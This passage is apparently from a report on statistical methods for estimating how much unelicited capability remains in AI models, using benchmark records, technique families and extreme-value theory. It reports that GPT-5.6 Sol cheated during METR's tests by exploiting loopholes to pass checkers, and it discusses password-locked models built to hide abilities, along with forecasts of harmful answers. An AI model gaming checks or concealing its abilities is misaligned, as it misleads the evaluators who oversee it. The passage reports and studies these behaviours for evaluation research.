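The count is much higher if it includes all attempts by anyone. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 2026. That list includes solutions found without any AI, so it doesn't measure what GPT-6 Astra could do with more effort. But it does show that far more than two problems were within somebody's reach at the time.

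The two counts serve different purposes. The official score gives every model the same budget, so differences in it reflect the models rather than the persistence of their users. However, one attempt per problem yields a single number and no curve. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, a single attempt will miss it 19 times out of 20. For another benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four attempts per problem, each with up to a million tokens of output, and requires a mathematician to confirm a solution before it enters the headline count. Four attempts would still miss a problem with a 5 per cent success rate about four times out of five.

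A count of all attempts catches more newly solved tasks, but nobody knows how much effort went into the attempts. On the same benchmark of unsolved problems, two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the first solution, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch then reproduced the result in its own scaffold, where three other models could also solve the problem at least some of the time. People rarely publish their failed attempts to solve a famous problem with a chatbot, so the outsiders' success can't be reliably plotted against effort.

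Solving an open problem also changes the benchmark, because later models may be trained on the published proof, and solving the problem would then no longer be a discovery. Epoch AI notes that none of the models it has evaluated has a published training cutoff later than June 2026, which is before any of the 68 problems was first solved. Newer models with later cutoffs will not have this protection.

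### Successes that broke the rules

A model may also pass the checker without doing the task. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The test suite has more than a hundred programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

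GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes and says METR normally scores such attempts as failures. The trade publication R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
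|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable readings. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had received sensitive information.)

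Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it could not cheat. Scoring the attempt as a failure assumes that it would have failed, which is too harsh if the loophole was merely the quickest way to finish, while scoring it as a success assumes that it would have succeeded. Even leaving the attempt out assumes that the attempts with cheating were otherwise like the rest. Transformer points out that leaving them out also removed data on some of the most informative tasks, and the interval is wide as a result.

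A count of solved tasks depends on the same decision as a time horizon does, and a count of tasks solved at least once is especially sensitive to it. If the checker wrongly accepts one attempt in a hundred on tasks the model cannot do, a single run would inflate the score by about one point per hundred such tasks. After 100 attempts, each of those tasks would have a 63 per cent chance of being counted as solved. With 50 impossible tasks, about 32 would be counted by mistake, and they would be added at a slowly declining rate, which is the same pattern that discovering hard but solvable tasks would produce.

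Researchers can limit the damage by reading the transcript of each task's first success before counting it. This is practical because a task enters the list only once. A benchmark of 100 tasks requires reading at most 100 transcripts, even if the model has made thousands of attempts.

### The benchmark's own size

Knowing the total number of tasks prevents absurd forecasts, such as 5,000 defects in a program that has 100, but the fixed total also limits what researchers can learn from the count. Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks and the model solves each with probability 0.2 per attempt. After 20 attempts it will have solved 59.3 of them on average, and the Goel-Okumoto curve will correctly imply that 0.7 remain. The curve flattens because almost no unsolved tasks are left in the benchmark, so it would look the same whether the model could solve a thousand harder problems or none.

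The estimated share remaining also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers choose. If they add 40 tasks far beyond the model's ability, the solved share falls from 99 to 59 per cent, although the model has not changed. Thomas Bloom picked the 68 Erdős problems from 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Easier problems from the same list would probably have given GPT-6 Astra a higher score for the same $300 per problem.

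## Counting each new technique family

Under this rule, researchers count one event the first time a new family of methods raises the best score so far. Later gains from the same family don't count. In the invented record, the better prompt in round 1 is an event, but the reworded prompt in round 2 isn't, because it belongs to the same family. The nine new bests come from four families, so they count as four events.

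The argument for counting families is that many score gains are refinements of one idea. Once a team has found that a model does better with a command line, it will probably adjust the accompanying instructions, the time limit and the amount of output the model sees. Each adjustment may set a new best score, but they all depend on one discovery, just as thousands of crashes can come from one bug. A new family is therefore closer to a root cause than a new best score is.

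*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) offers some evidence that refining a strategy and discovering a new one are different activities. It tracked how benchmark scores rose as an AI agent used more tokens to train another model further. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the score rose 51.8 points over the first half of the tokens and 9.8 over the second. When a harder task called for a strategy that the agent had not started with, extra tokens led only to refinements of the old one.

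From 51.8 and 9.8, the two-halves formula estimates that 2.3 points remain. That may be about right for the strategy in use, but the record has no information about strategies the agent never tried.

### Three lists of techniques

The rule needs a list of families, and the published lists differ. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts techniques into five families: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing several answers and picking one) and data (making better material for fine-tuning). The AI Security Institute's list of July 2025 also has five families, but it separates multi-agent setups from other scaffolds and leaves out fine-tuning.

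*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Besides prompts, it concentrates on settings: how randomly the model picks its words, how much it reasons before answering, which company's servers run it and whether its safeguards are on.

| Technique | Davidson and colleagues | AI Security Institute | NAAIMES |
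|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Prompting | Prompting | Prompting |
| Picking the best of several answers | Solution choice | Several candidate answers | A scoring choice |
| Several copies working together | Scaffolding | Multi-agent setups | Out of scope |
| Fine-tuning on better data | Data | Not listed | Not listed |
| Raising the reasoning effort | Not listed | Not listed | A setting of its own |

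Some techniques have changed category over time. In 2023, getting a model to reason at length took a prompt, such as a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, so Davidson and colleagues classify this as prompting. Newer models have a setting for it. The 2023 categories also overlap, as they acknowledge, because scaffolds commonly produce several candidate answers, which also falls under another category.

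These differences can change an estimate. Suppose the change at round 18 of the invented record had been an ordinary agent scaffold instead of one more copy of the model. Under the institute's list, the scaffold would be a new family, so the two halves would contain three and two families, and the formula would give an estimate of four remaining families. Under the 2023 list, it would belong to the same family as the copies from round 12, so the counts would stay at three and one and the estimate would be half a family.

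### Merging and splitting

Researchers can group the same record into families in different ways. Of the nine new bests, two each came from prompting, tool use and best-of-several selection, and three came from the multi-agent scaffold. One researcher could reasonably merge best-of-several selection with the multi-agent scaffold, since both run the model several times on one task. Another could split the multi-agent scaffold into three families, because using several copies, giving them clear roles and choosing their number are separate decisions.

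The species estimate used for solved tasks also applies here, with each of the nine new bests as an observation and each technique family as a species. The estimate depends on how many families have appeared exactly once and how many have appeared exactly twice.

| Grouping | Families first seen in rounds 1–10 | Families first seen in rounds 11–20 | Remaining (two halves) | Families seen once | Remaining (species estimate) |
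|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-several and multi-agent merged | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four families | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent split into three | 3 | 3 | no estimate | 3 | 1.3 |
| Every change its own family | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | no estimate |

Splitting one family into three raises the species estimate of undiscovered families from zero to 1.3, and the estimated chance that the next new best will come from a new family from zero to one in three. Under the two-halves formula, the search looks nearly complete before the split, but afterward the formula gives no indication of when it will end.

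Splitting only the newest technique family causes the harm here, since splitting every family by the same factor would leave a constant ratio that cancels out. Researchers may well split only the newest, because they remember the details of their latest idea best. Software testers also disagree over how to count faults, but they can at least check their counts against repairs.

Fixing the list before the work starts would prevent regrouping, but it would also limit the count. The institute's list allows at most five events, and the invented record already contains four, so no more than one could remain, whatever curve the researchers fit. A method nobody had thought of when the list was written would either go uncounted or be put in the wrong category.

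### Four or five events

With four families, the two-halves formula can give only two finite estimates of how many remain: zero if all four turned up in the first half, and half a family if three did. With five families, the possible estimates are zero, a third and four, so one family turning up slightly later can raise the estimate from a third of a family to four. Even if families turned up at a constant rate, at least three out of four families would fall in the first half about 31 per cent of the time by chance.

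Waiting for more new technique families is hardly practical, because Davidson and colleagues drew on the published work of many research groups and needed only five categories for the fourteen techniques they analysed.

Counting technique families also gives each one the same weight and leaves out any gains from improving it later, which may differ between families. Davidson and colleagues suspect that picking the most common or best-rated answer is a one-time gain, because there may not be a much better way to choose. Tools and prompts, by contrast, had already gone through several rounds of improvement by 2023.

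### A change of harness worth 36 points

Different technique families produce very unequal gains, as a recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, which scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores under two harnesses (scaffolds).

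The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, which is called compaction. The best scores were 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter, at different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, a gain of 36 points.

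| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |

Reasoning effort and context management are separate families, but the size of each gain depends on which comes first. If researchers start with low effort and the Standard harness, raising the effort to the maximum adds 45.2 points, and then changing the harness adds 35.9. If they change the harness first, it adds 80.5 points, and raising the effort afterwards adds 0.6. The final score is the same, but reasoning effort looks like a major discovery in the first order and like noise in the second. With a minimum step of four points, researchers would count two events in the first order and one in the second.

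The gain also depends on how low the baseline was. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. An evaluator who had used those settings from the start would have had a higher baseline and would never have recorded this family.

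OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, since its engineers then recommend the company's own interface. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra found an effect in the same direction with a different model and different games. Neither test separates retained reasoning from compaction, so it is unclear whether they are one technique family or two, or how much each contributed to the 25 points.

### Measuring one technique at a time

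Researchers can find out what each technique contributes by adding techniques one at a time. Davidson and colleagues reproduce the results of doing this with AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding contests. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model that produced 1,000 candidate programs per problem. The solve rate started at 6.7 per cent and, after each addition, was 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2 per cent.

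Three of the six techniques lowered the score when they were added, although another order might have given different results. The other three each set a new best, and all of them changed the fine-tuning process. Only the last technique, which groups candidate programs that behave alike and submits one from each group, concerned the choice of solution. Davidson and colleagues list all six under solution choice, so a log based on their categories would credit the gain to solution choice, which did not help in this test.

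Researchers can also deliberately hide an ability by training a model to do well only if the prompt contains a password, then try to bring out the ability without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a narrow field. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgement of each answer, often worked too but was less reliable. Both methods belong to the data family on the 2023 list.

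*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used password-locked models and a new kind of locked model that resists elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting elicited the hidden ability in both, while activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind of model. From the multiple-choice results alone, prompting would have looked sufficient, with no sign that the coding task needed another technique family. The results also suggest that combining techniques helps.

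Unlike with ordinary models, researchers know how much capability there is to find in a password-locked model. They could use this to test a counting rule by counting the technique families that raise the score, estimating how much capability remains, and comparing the estimate with the score that the password gives. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* cautions that these hidden abilities differ from elicitation failures that arise naturally, so a rule that passed might still fail on ordinary models.

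The effect of one technique family can also depend on another. *Humains-Junior* (2025) tested a small model on 500 questions in all four combinations of fine-tuning and scaffold, and the scaffold's benefit depended on the fine-tuning. Researchers who tried the scaffold before fine-tuning might have recorded it as a failure and never tried it again.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones in 72 runs. The tasks required reasoning about what other people know and believe. The best scaffold raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the weaker models, from 49 to 91 per cent. The gains came mainly from moving unreliable reasoning into program code, sending each type of question to its own procedure and enforcing the answer format. Asking the model to reason longer or produce more samples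 helped less.

The builders chose their own mixtures of techniques, so these results are associations, not controlled comparisons of single techniques. On one of the four benchmarks, they also found that fixed rules could give the answers. A new best score reached with such rules depends more on the program than on the model, so evaluators have to decide whether it counts as elicitation.

### Families that stop paying

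A technique family that improves one model's performance may not improve the next model's. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested AI agents on machine-learning engineering. With capable models, adding search trees, separate planners or several coordinated workers to a plain coding session helped little and often hurt performance. One hypothesis in the paper is that developers now train models inside coding sessions, so the models have already learned what a scaffold used to supply. If this is right, the number of families still to be found can fall when a new model comes out, even though nobody has discovered anything.

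*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) still found a benefit from scaffolding with GPT-5.6 Sol. A small change to the agent's prompt raised the average score in all four ARC-AGI-3 comparisons and in seven of eight on a maze benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the effects were small and mixed. The same change therefore counts as an event on some benchmarks and not on others. The change also increased token use, and the paper leaves open whether scaffolds work through better use of information or only through more computation. If more computation explains the gain, it counts as greater effort on the horizontal axis, not as a new family.

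### Compute-equivalent gain

Since families are so unequal, researchers could weight each one by its size. Points on a benchmark are a poor unit, because five points on one test may mean much more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues instead use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training to get the same improvement. They define it in four steps:

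1. Train a model with an amount of computation C and measure its score.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of training computation that would reach the new score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model trained as a checker picked the best. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters and no checker. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much computation, so the gain is equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

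If no suitable larger model exists, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assume that the score rises by equal amounts each time the computation is multiplied by the same factor. In one case, using 200 times as much computation raised the score by 20 points, and improving the checker raised it by 8. The improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying the computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Technique | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain |
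|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Tools | Above 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | From about 2 to above 26, depending on the benchmark |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Above 10 on programming tasks |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 answers | Solution choice | Above 26 on mathematics |
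| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | Data | Above 3,900 for following instructions, none on many other benchmarks |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The gains vary too much within each row for one number to describe a family.

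Refinements can also produce larger gains than the discoveries before them. The six AlphaCode techniques together produced a gain of about 6. With those techniques in place, raising the number of candidate programs from 1,000 to a million produced a gain of more than 100. The family rule would not count that increase in candidates as an event.

A large gain may also mean only that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. If 200 times the computation had added 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have a gain of about 69. In one case, the equal-steps assumption gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They also warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make their own techniques look good. Many agent scaffolds have no calculable gain, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code no matter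 how long it is trained.

The gain may also change with the size of the model, so a method that helps large models more can seem to improve over time when only the models have grown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) handles this problem for training methods by treating the gain as a function of the computation used.

If techniques worked independently, their gains would multiply, so two families with gains of 5 and 20 would have a combined gain of 100. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined gain is lower, but they found too few studies to check. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, similarly multiply shares of performance. If an evaluator falls short on nine aspects of elicitation and keeps 90 per cent of the performance on each, 39 per cent of the total performance remains. They add that independence is a simplification, since the aspects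 interact and can compensate for one another.

The assumption fails badly for the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Starting from 98.6 per cent, switching to the Standard harness alone keeps 64 per cent of the score, and switching to low reasoning effort alone keeps 99 per cent. Multiplying these effects predicts a score of about 62 per cent for low effort on the Standard harness, but GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent.

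*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements after training are worth a further factor of three each year. A steady factor of three would mean that the gains are not levelling off. But the estimate covers the whole industry and uses calendar time, which gave poor results as a measure of test effort at Tandem.

### A log and a warning

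A count of technique families can help document the search. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record what they changed in each iteration, why they changed it and how it affected the results, and to list the settings they discarded. The AI Security Institute's researchers also report negative results, partly so that colleagues do not repeat the same work. If the log also notes how much effort went into each kind of method and what else was enabled at the time, a reader can see which kinds are missing. In the invented record, for example, a reader can see without a curve that nobody tried an agent scaffold or fine-tuning.

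If the latest new kind of method in the log still raised the score, the evaluators have little basis for claiming that they have found nearly everything. In the invented example, the score rose from 26 to 33 when the researchers first tried the multi-agent scaffold in round 12, so a team that had stopped after round 10 would have missed seven tasks.

The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. If five new kinds of method all fail to raise the score, the chance that the next one will raise it could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After ten failures, it could still be as high as 26 per cent. Both figures assume that the untried methods resemble the tried ones, and they cover only methods that somebody has thought of. Context management has no entry of its own on any of the three published lists, so a log organised by one of them would not have shown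 it as untried on ARC-AGI-3.

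## Modelling the score instead of counting events

Counting events ignores the size of each gain, so researchers may prefer to model the score itself. They then don't have to define a discovery, but they do have to choose a scale for the score, and that choice can affect the estimate as much as a counting rule would.

### Treating each point as a fault

The simplest method keeps the Goel-Okumoto curve but fits it to score points instead of faults. Suppose a score rises by 30 points in the first half of the effort and by 15 in the second. The two-halves formula gives a total of 60 points, of which 15, or 25 per cent, remain to be gained.

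If the benchmark's scores ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, the gains would be 300 and 150, and the share remaining would still be 25 per cent. The error bars would change, though, because the table uses the standard error formula from the fish surveys, which treats every point as a separate catch.

| Scale | Gains in the two halves | Estimated total | Standard error | Standard error in original points |
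|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 30 and 15 | 60 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 0–1,000 | 300 and 150 | 600 | 42 | 4.2 |
| 0–10,000 | 3,000 and 1,500 | 6,000 | 134 | 1.3 |

Each tenfold change of scale divides the error by √10, or about 3.2, without any new runs of the model. Counting each defect several times creates the same false precision.

Score points also cannot be identified individually, as faults can. Two configurations that both score 41 may have solved different tasks, so the 41st point is not a specific item that one run can find and another can find again.

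### Fitting a curve to the score

Researchers can instead fit a curve with a ceiling directly to the best-so-far score:

S(t) = S₀ + A(1 − e^(−bt))

Here S₀ is the score before elicitation, A is the largest gain elicitation can produce, and b sets how quickly the score approaches S₀ + A. The curve has the same shape as the Goel-Okumoto curve, but A is an amount of score and need not be a whole number.

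The estimated ceiling depends on how researchers fit the curve. These are the results for the invented record of 20 rounds, in which the score rose from 10 to 33 tasks out of 60.

| Method | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Least squares on the best-so-far score after each round | 34.5 |
| Maximum likelihood on the gain in each round | 35.4 |
| Two halves | 38.4 |

Least squares, which minimises the squared distances between curve and data, is the most common fitting method but the least suitable here. It treats the 20 scores as separate measurements, but each best-so-far score includes all the earlier gains. The score was 33 after rounds 18, 19 and 20, and least squares counts this as three pieces of evidence for a plateau near 33. Gains in separate rounds overlap less, so they are better data to fit. At Tandem, Wood preferred maximum likelihood for confidence intervals, although a variant of least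 squares gave him better estimates of the total.

The best-so-far score also rises through luck alone, as the coin-toss configuration showed, and the curve would count that rise as capability. An error model for a maximum can correct for this. If F_i(x) is the probability that run i scores at most x, and the runs are independent, the best of n runs is at most x with probability

F₁(x) × F₂(x) × … × Fₙ(x)

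Fitting this product separates how well the runs score in general from the benefit of making many of them. Researchers need to know how much scores vary between identical runs, which they can measure by repeating one configuration.

Even a good error model is not enough to determine whether there is a ceiling. A logarithmic curve fits the 20 scores slightly better than the saturating one, and both typically miss by about one task. But after 100 rounds the saturating curve is still below 35, while the logarithmic curve is at about 49. The logarithmic curve cannot hold indefinitely, because after about 300 rounds it passes 60, the number of tasks on the benchmark.

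### Events with sizes

A marked process keeps the events but attaches a size to each. Insurers and safety engineers use the basic version, called a compound Poisson process, for accidents. As *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) describes it, the model has two parts, the rate at which accidents occur and the loss from each one. For elicitation, the events are new bests, which arrive at a falling rate, and the sizes are the gains:

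remaining capability = expected remaining events × expected gain size

This is how the invented record's three remaining new bests became 7.7 more tasks, at 2.6 tasks each.

The marked process also removes the false precision. The variance of the total future gain is the expected number of events multiplied by the average squared gain. The nine gains in the record have an average square of 9.2, so with three more events expected, the variance is about 28. The forecast is therefore 7.7 tasks with a standard deviation of 5.3, even if researchers knew the rate and the typical gain sizes exactly. On a scale ten times as long, both the forecast and its standard deviation would be ten times as large, so the relative error would be the same.

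The forecast assumes that future gains will be as large as past ones. Suppose instead that the average gain changes by a factor r with each further ten rounds. The number of new bests halves over the same stretch, so the points gained change by a factor r/2 each time. Starting from the seven tasks gained in the last ten rounds, the sum of all future gains is

7 × (r/2) / (1 − r/2)

| Change in gain size every ten rounds (r) | Tasks still to come | Ceiling |
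|---|---|---|
| Halves (0.5) | 2.3 | 35.3 |
| Shrinks as it did in the record (0.875) | 5.4 | 38.4 |
| Stays the same (1) | 7 | 40 |
| Grows by half (1.5) | 21 | 54 |
| Doubles (2) | No limit | None |

The second row matches the estimate from counting points, so counting points amounts to assuming that gains keep shrinking at the observed rate. The third row gives 7 instead of 7.7 because gains in the last ten rounds were slightly below average. It is not clear from the record which row is right. The average gain fell from 2.7 tasks to 2.3, but the second average comes from only three gains.

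*Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (2024) judges a program by the total size of its remaining bugs rather than their number. In size-biased sampling, larger items are more likely to be found, so the remaining ones tend to be small. Elicitation gains may not follow this pattern, because a large gain can depend on a technique that nobody has tried yet. For example, switching GPT-6 Astra's harness added 36 points after raising the reasoning effort had stopped helping much.

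### Models of gradual wear

Hardware engineers often have to predict failures before any have happened, so they measure wear instead. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, write the measurement at time t as

y(t) = D(t) + ε(t)

where D(t) is the true path of the wear and ε(t) is random error. One of their examples follows 15 lasers that need more and more current to give the same light. A laser has failed when its current has risen by 10 per cent, and the fitted paths show when each is likely to get there. "Time" can be any measure of use, such as the mileage of a tyre, so it could also be elicitation effort. A rising score would take the place of growing wear.

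Other degradation models describe the changes between one measurement and the next. According to *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026), the gamma and inverse Gaussian processes require a path that always rises, while a Wiener process, a random walk in continuous time with a steady drift, can describe data that fluctuate. The score of the latest configuration goes up and down, so a Wiener process could suit it. The best-so-far score never falls, which seems to favour a gamma process.

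In a gamma process, the gains in separate stretches of effort are independent, and each follows a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. If the average path is the saturating curve, the gain between t₁ and t₂ has

mean = A(e^(−bt₁) − e^(−bt₂))

variance = β × mean

In this model, β sets how irregular the path is and has the same units as the score. Multiplying the score by ten also multiplies β by ten, so the model does not produce false precision either.

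The gamma process does not quite fit the best-so-far score, because the process rises in every interval and the score stayed flat in 11 of the 20 rounds. *Online Bayesian prediction of remaining useful life for gamma degradation process* (2022) describes the gamma process as the limit of a compound Poisson process. In that limit, the jumps become so frequent and so small that the flat stretches disappear. The gamma process suits metal that wears a little with every use, but the compound Poisson process is more natural for a score that jumps when somebody has an idea.

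Engineers also have two kinds of evidence that elicitation researchers lack. They can test many units of the same product, and the differences between 15 lasers show how far a sixteenth might stray from the average, whereas an elicitation record follows one model along one path. Engineers can also use the physics of the wear to choose the formula for D(t). To predict the life of an amplifier chip designed to run at 80 °C, they test it at 150 to 237 °C, which speeds up its decline. Nobody knows a law that would justify a particular curve for scores.

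### Estimating a ceiling from the highest scores

Extreme-value theory estimates an upper limit without using the order of the runs. It rests on a theorem, set out in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), about the highest of many independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must be one of three types. The Weibull type has a finite upper limit, the Fréchet type has no limit and a heavy upper tail, and the Gumbel type lies between them.

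In practice, statisticians take the scores above some high threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. As *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) explains, it has a finite upper limit only when ξ is negative:

ceiling = u − σ/ξ

The ceiling is very sensitive to ξ. With a threshold of 30 tasks and a scale of 4, the ceiling is 40 tasks when ξ is −0.4, 50 when ξ is −0.2 and 70 when ξ is −0.1, and there is no ceiling when ξ is zero.

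The method works best in sport, where results are plentiful. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used 25,244 times by 5,618 men to estimate ξ at about −0.2. They put the fastest possible time at 9.56 seconds, with a 95 per cent confidence bound of 9.49, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. They did not extrapolate the history of world records, the equivalent of fitting the best-so-far score, because it contains few data. They also wanted to know how fast somebody could run under current conditions, whereas extrapolating the history would estimate this for the distant future.

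An endpoint estimated from elicitation runs would likewise hold only for the kinds of configuration already in the sample. The other requirements are also hard to meet:

- **Many runs.** Einmahl and He relied on roughly the top 5 per cent of times, or about 1,260 results. The top 5 per cent of 20 runs is one score.
- **Independent runs.** Their method allows each athlete a different limit, so configurations may differ in quality as well. But researchers choose each configuration in the light of earlier scores.
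- **Fine measurement.** Einmahl and He spread tied times evenly over the hundredth of a second to which officials had rounded them. On a benchmark of 60 tasks, ties are much more common.

Weightlifting has a similar problem, because lifters know their own strength and declare the weight before each attempt. Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, found that after a successful first lift, the second succeeds about six times in ten whether the lifter adds two kilograms or ten. The choice of weight is therefore much more informative than the outcome. His model estimates each lifter's unobserved strength from all the attempts and treats the declared weights as evidence. When he fitted the same distribution only to the best lifts, the men's ceilings came out six and twelve kilograms higher, because a best lift often includes some luck.

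Leonelli also reports the probability that a ceiling exists, which is above 99.9 per cent for men and 96 and 94 per cent for the two women's lifts. An elicitation estimate could include this kind of probability, since a single number doesn't show the possibility that ξ is zero or more, which would mean there is no ceiling.

The theory also describes how gains shrink near a ceiling. *A framework for statistical modelling of the extremes of longitudinal data* (2023) gives a formula for the expected next record in swimming. Rearranging it shows that a new record closes, on average, a fraction −ξ/(1 − ξ) of the remaining distance to the limit. This fraction is 18 per cent for the men's 100 metres breaststroke, where ξ is about −0.22, and one half for evenly spread scores, where ξ is −1.

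In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme-value theory to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer, rather than to benchmark scores. They generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions and measured the probability p that each request would elicit the harmful answer. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time.

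Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast from ten values is sensitive to which requests are in the sample. They also drew all the requests from one fixed source, so the results do not cover an attacker who learns from failures. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) adds that all extrapolation depends on assumptions and that checking its accuracy is extremely difficult. Jones and colleagues could check their forecast only because they had also generated the larger set.

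### Points or log-odds

Jones and colleagues fitted their line to −ln(−ln p) instead of p. That quantity can take any value, and every value converts back to a forecast between 0 and 100 per cent. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), has the same property and is more common.

Percentage points and log-odds can rank gains in opposite orders. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is larger than a rise from 90 to 95 per cent in percentage points (10 against 5), but smaller in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75). The first rise takes the model from 1 success per failure to 1.5, and the second takes it from 9 to 19.

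A whole record can therefore appear to flatten on one scale and accelerate on the other. Suppose a score starts at 50 per cent, reaches 80 halfway through the effort and ends at 95. The gains in the two halves are 30 and 15 points, so progress halves, but in log-odds they are 1.39 and 1.56, so progress speeds up. On the log-odds scale, the two-halves formula therefore gives no estimate of a total.

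In this case, the estimate from points puts the ceiling at 110 per cent, which is a warning sign. The estimated ceiling always exceeds 100 per cent when a record's gains shrink in points but grow in log-odds, because the failure rate then falls by a larger factor in the second half of the record than in the first. A curve that levels off at or below 100 per cent cannot produce that pattern.

If both scales give an estimate, the difference may be modest. For the invented record, the estimated ceiling is 38.4 tasks on the points scale and 36.7 tasks on the log-odds scale. The share remaining is 19 per cent on the points scale and 12 per cent on the log-odds scale, so a report that quotes a share must also name the scale.

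The right scale depends on the purpose. Points suit a user whose benefit grows with each task completed. Log-odds suit comparisons of ability, because in the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, the log-odds of success on a task equal ability minus difficulty. For a score across many tasks, this relationship holds exactly only if all the tasks are equally difficult.

### Jumps that come from the metric

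Researchers disputed the choice of scale when debating whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. Some had reported "emergent" abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers scored the answers could produce the jump.

Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match metric gives credit only if all five are right, which has probability p⁵. Another metric counts the wrong digits, which average 5(1 − p) per answer.

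| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact match | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

At each step, the chance of getting a digit right rises by a constant amount, and the number of wrong digits falls by a constant amount. The exact-match score, however, rises by 14 points at the first step and 42 at the second.

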